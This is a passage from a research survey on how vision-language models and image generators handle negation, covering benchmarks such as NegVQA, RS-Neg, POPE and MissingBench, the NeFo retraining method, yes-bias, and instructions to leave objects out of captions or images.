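The fixed rule told the models to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. This procedure is correct on NegVQA, yet Qwen3VL-2B's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 29.8%. A model that couldn't identify the answer would have stayed near chance, which is 50%. Unless many of its replies were unusable, Qwen3VL-2B most likely answered the positive question and then failed to switch to the other option.

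These results don't show whether the model misreads the question or reads it correctly and then chooses the wrong answer. Researchers could test this by asking the model which options satisfy the question before it picks one. If it lists the right option and then picks the other, the error is in the choice.

There is little evidence on current closed models. GPT-4o dates from 2024. In the most relevant newer results, from Yoon and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 still often repeated their original answers to visual questions.

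### Captions that deny something

A chat model can also be given a caption that denies a visible object, such as "a harbour with no boats" for a harbour full of boats. The closest test of whether it rejects such a caption is part of RS-Neg. The model chooses the right caption from four, at least one of which contains a negation, as encoders do in NegBench. Random guessing would score 25%.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 54.3% on these 5,675 questions, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 57.3%. RS-LLaVA, a model specialized in satellite and aerial images, scored 23.7%. These scores don't isolate the effect of negation, because a model may also choose the wrong caption when it can't make out a small boat, and there is no score for the same pictures with purely positive captions. Han and colleagues compared accuracy with and without negation on two other tasks, and found that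 negation lowered it by an average of 8.6% on yes-or-no questions and 21.3% on scene classification.

They also propose a repair, NeFo, which briefly retrains a model on the unlabelled questions it receives. For each question with a negation word, NeFo makes a second version without it. It then adjusts the model so that its answers to the two versions differ more, while its answers to the version without the negation stay close to what they were. Retraining on 300 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on the caption questions from 54.3% to 65.5%.

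NeFo assumes that removing a negation always reverses the answer. If a picture shows no river, "a river with boats" and "a river with no boats" are both false, but NeFo still trains the model to answer the two differently. ALiT, a training method from Yoon and colleagues, has a similar weakness.

### Inventing objects or ignoring "no"

Chat models also describe things that aren't in the picture, a failure known as object hallucination. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes the standard test, POPE, which asks "Is there a {object} in the image?" about equal numbers of present and absent objects. In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with what the picture shows, such as a refrigerator when the picture shows a kitchen without one. The questions contain no negation, so a model that wrongly answers "yes" has invented an object rather than ignored a "not".

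The two failures can look alike in a test with negated statements. The table shows how four imaginary models would judge "There is a car" and "There is no car" for a street with a car and one without.

| Model | Car visible: "a car" | Car visible: "no car" | Empty street: "a car" | Empty street: "no car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | False | False | True |
| Invents cars | True | False | True | False |
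| Ignores "no" | True | True | False | False |
| Always agrees | True | True | True | True |

When shown an image of an empty street, a model that invents cars and a model that ignores "no" both wrongly reject the statement "There is no car". Only the statement "There is a car" distinguishes them, because the model that invents cars accepts it and the other correctly rejects it.

Models' tendency to agree is a problem in such tests. According to *H-POPE* (2024), models lean towards "yes" when asked whether an object exists and usually towards "no" when asked about an attribute. The same bias could explain some odd results on the negated questions that Han and colleagues took from FloodNet, a set of flood images. Qwen2.5-VL answered only 40.1% of the existence questions correctly, while RS-LLaVA, which did no better than guessing on captions, got 94.1%. Qwen2.5-VL reached 82.5% after NeFo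 training, but much of that gain could come from a change in how readily it says "yes".

A model could also learn to answer some test questions without looking at the picture, because their answer is always the same. In *VQA-LOL* (2020), an early test of negated and combined visual questions, some questions deny a statement that is always true of the picture and join it to another question with "and", so the answer is always "No".

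Models can also fail to notice that something is missing from an image. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on familiar objects with an expected part removed. An invented example would be a bicycle without a front wheel. The models often reported the missing part as present, sometimes even after an external tool had indicated that it was absent. Some appeared to assume that the part was hidden or outside the frame. Additional reasoning helped little. The models fail to notice the absence, probably because they rely on what such objects normally look like. A model with this problem would also wrongly reject a caption saying "no front wheel", however well it understood "no".

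### Leaving an object out

A user may want a caption that omits something visible, such as a description of a living room that doesn't mention the television. This differs from the text experiments with forbidden words because the picture, as well as the prompt, can lead the model to use the word.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IF-VidCap*, come closest to testing it. They wrote 1,400 instructions for describing short videos, with an average of six requirements each, and tested 20 models. In their error analysis, they list difficulty with excluding keywords as a common failure and report that models handle positive requirements better, but they give no separate figure for exclusions, so the size of the problem is unknown. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, met 88% of the format requirements and 59% of the content requirements, but the content requirements include much besides exclusions.

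A better test would include the controls missing from Mann and colleagues' experiment. The model would caption each picture three times, once with no special instruction, once with the instruction "mention the television" and once with "do not mention the television".

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) tests part of this comparison in image generators. Its prompts mention things that don't belong in the scene, for instance because a character is only thinking about them. Adding the sentence "No {target} should appear in the image" reduced the share of GPT-Image-1.5's images showing the unwanted thing from 89% to 14% on prompts about mental states, and from 57% to 8% on figurative prompts. Five open generators didn't follow the instruction. So at least one recent closed system can usually leave out what a prompt forbids, though generating an image is a different task from describing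 one.
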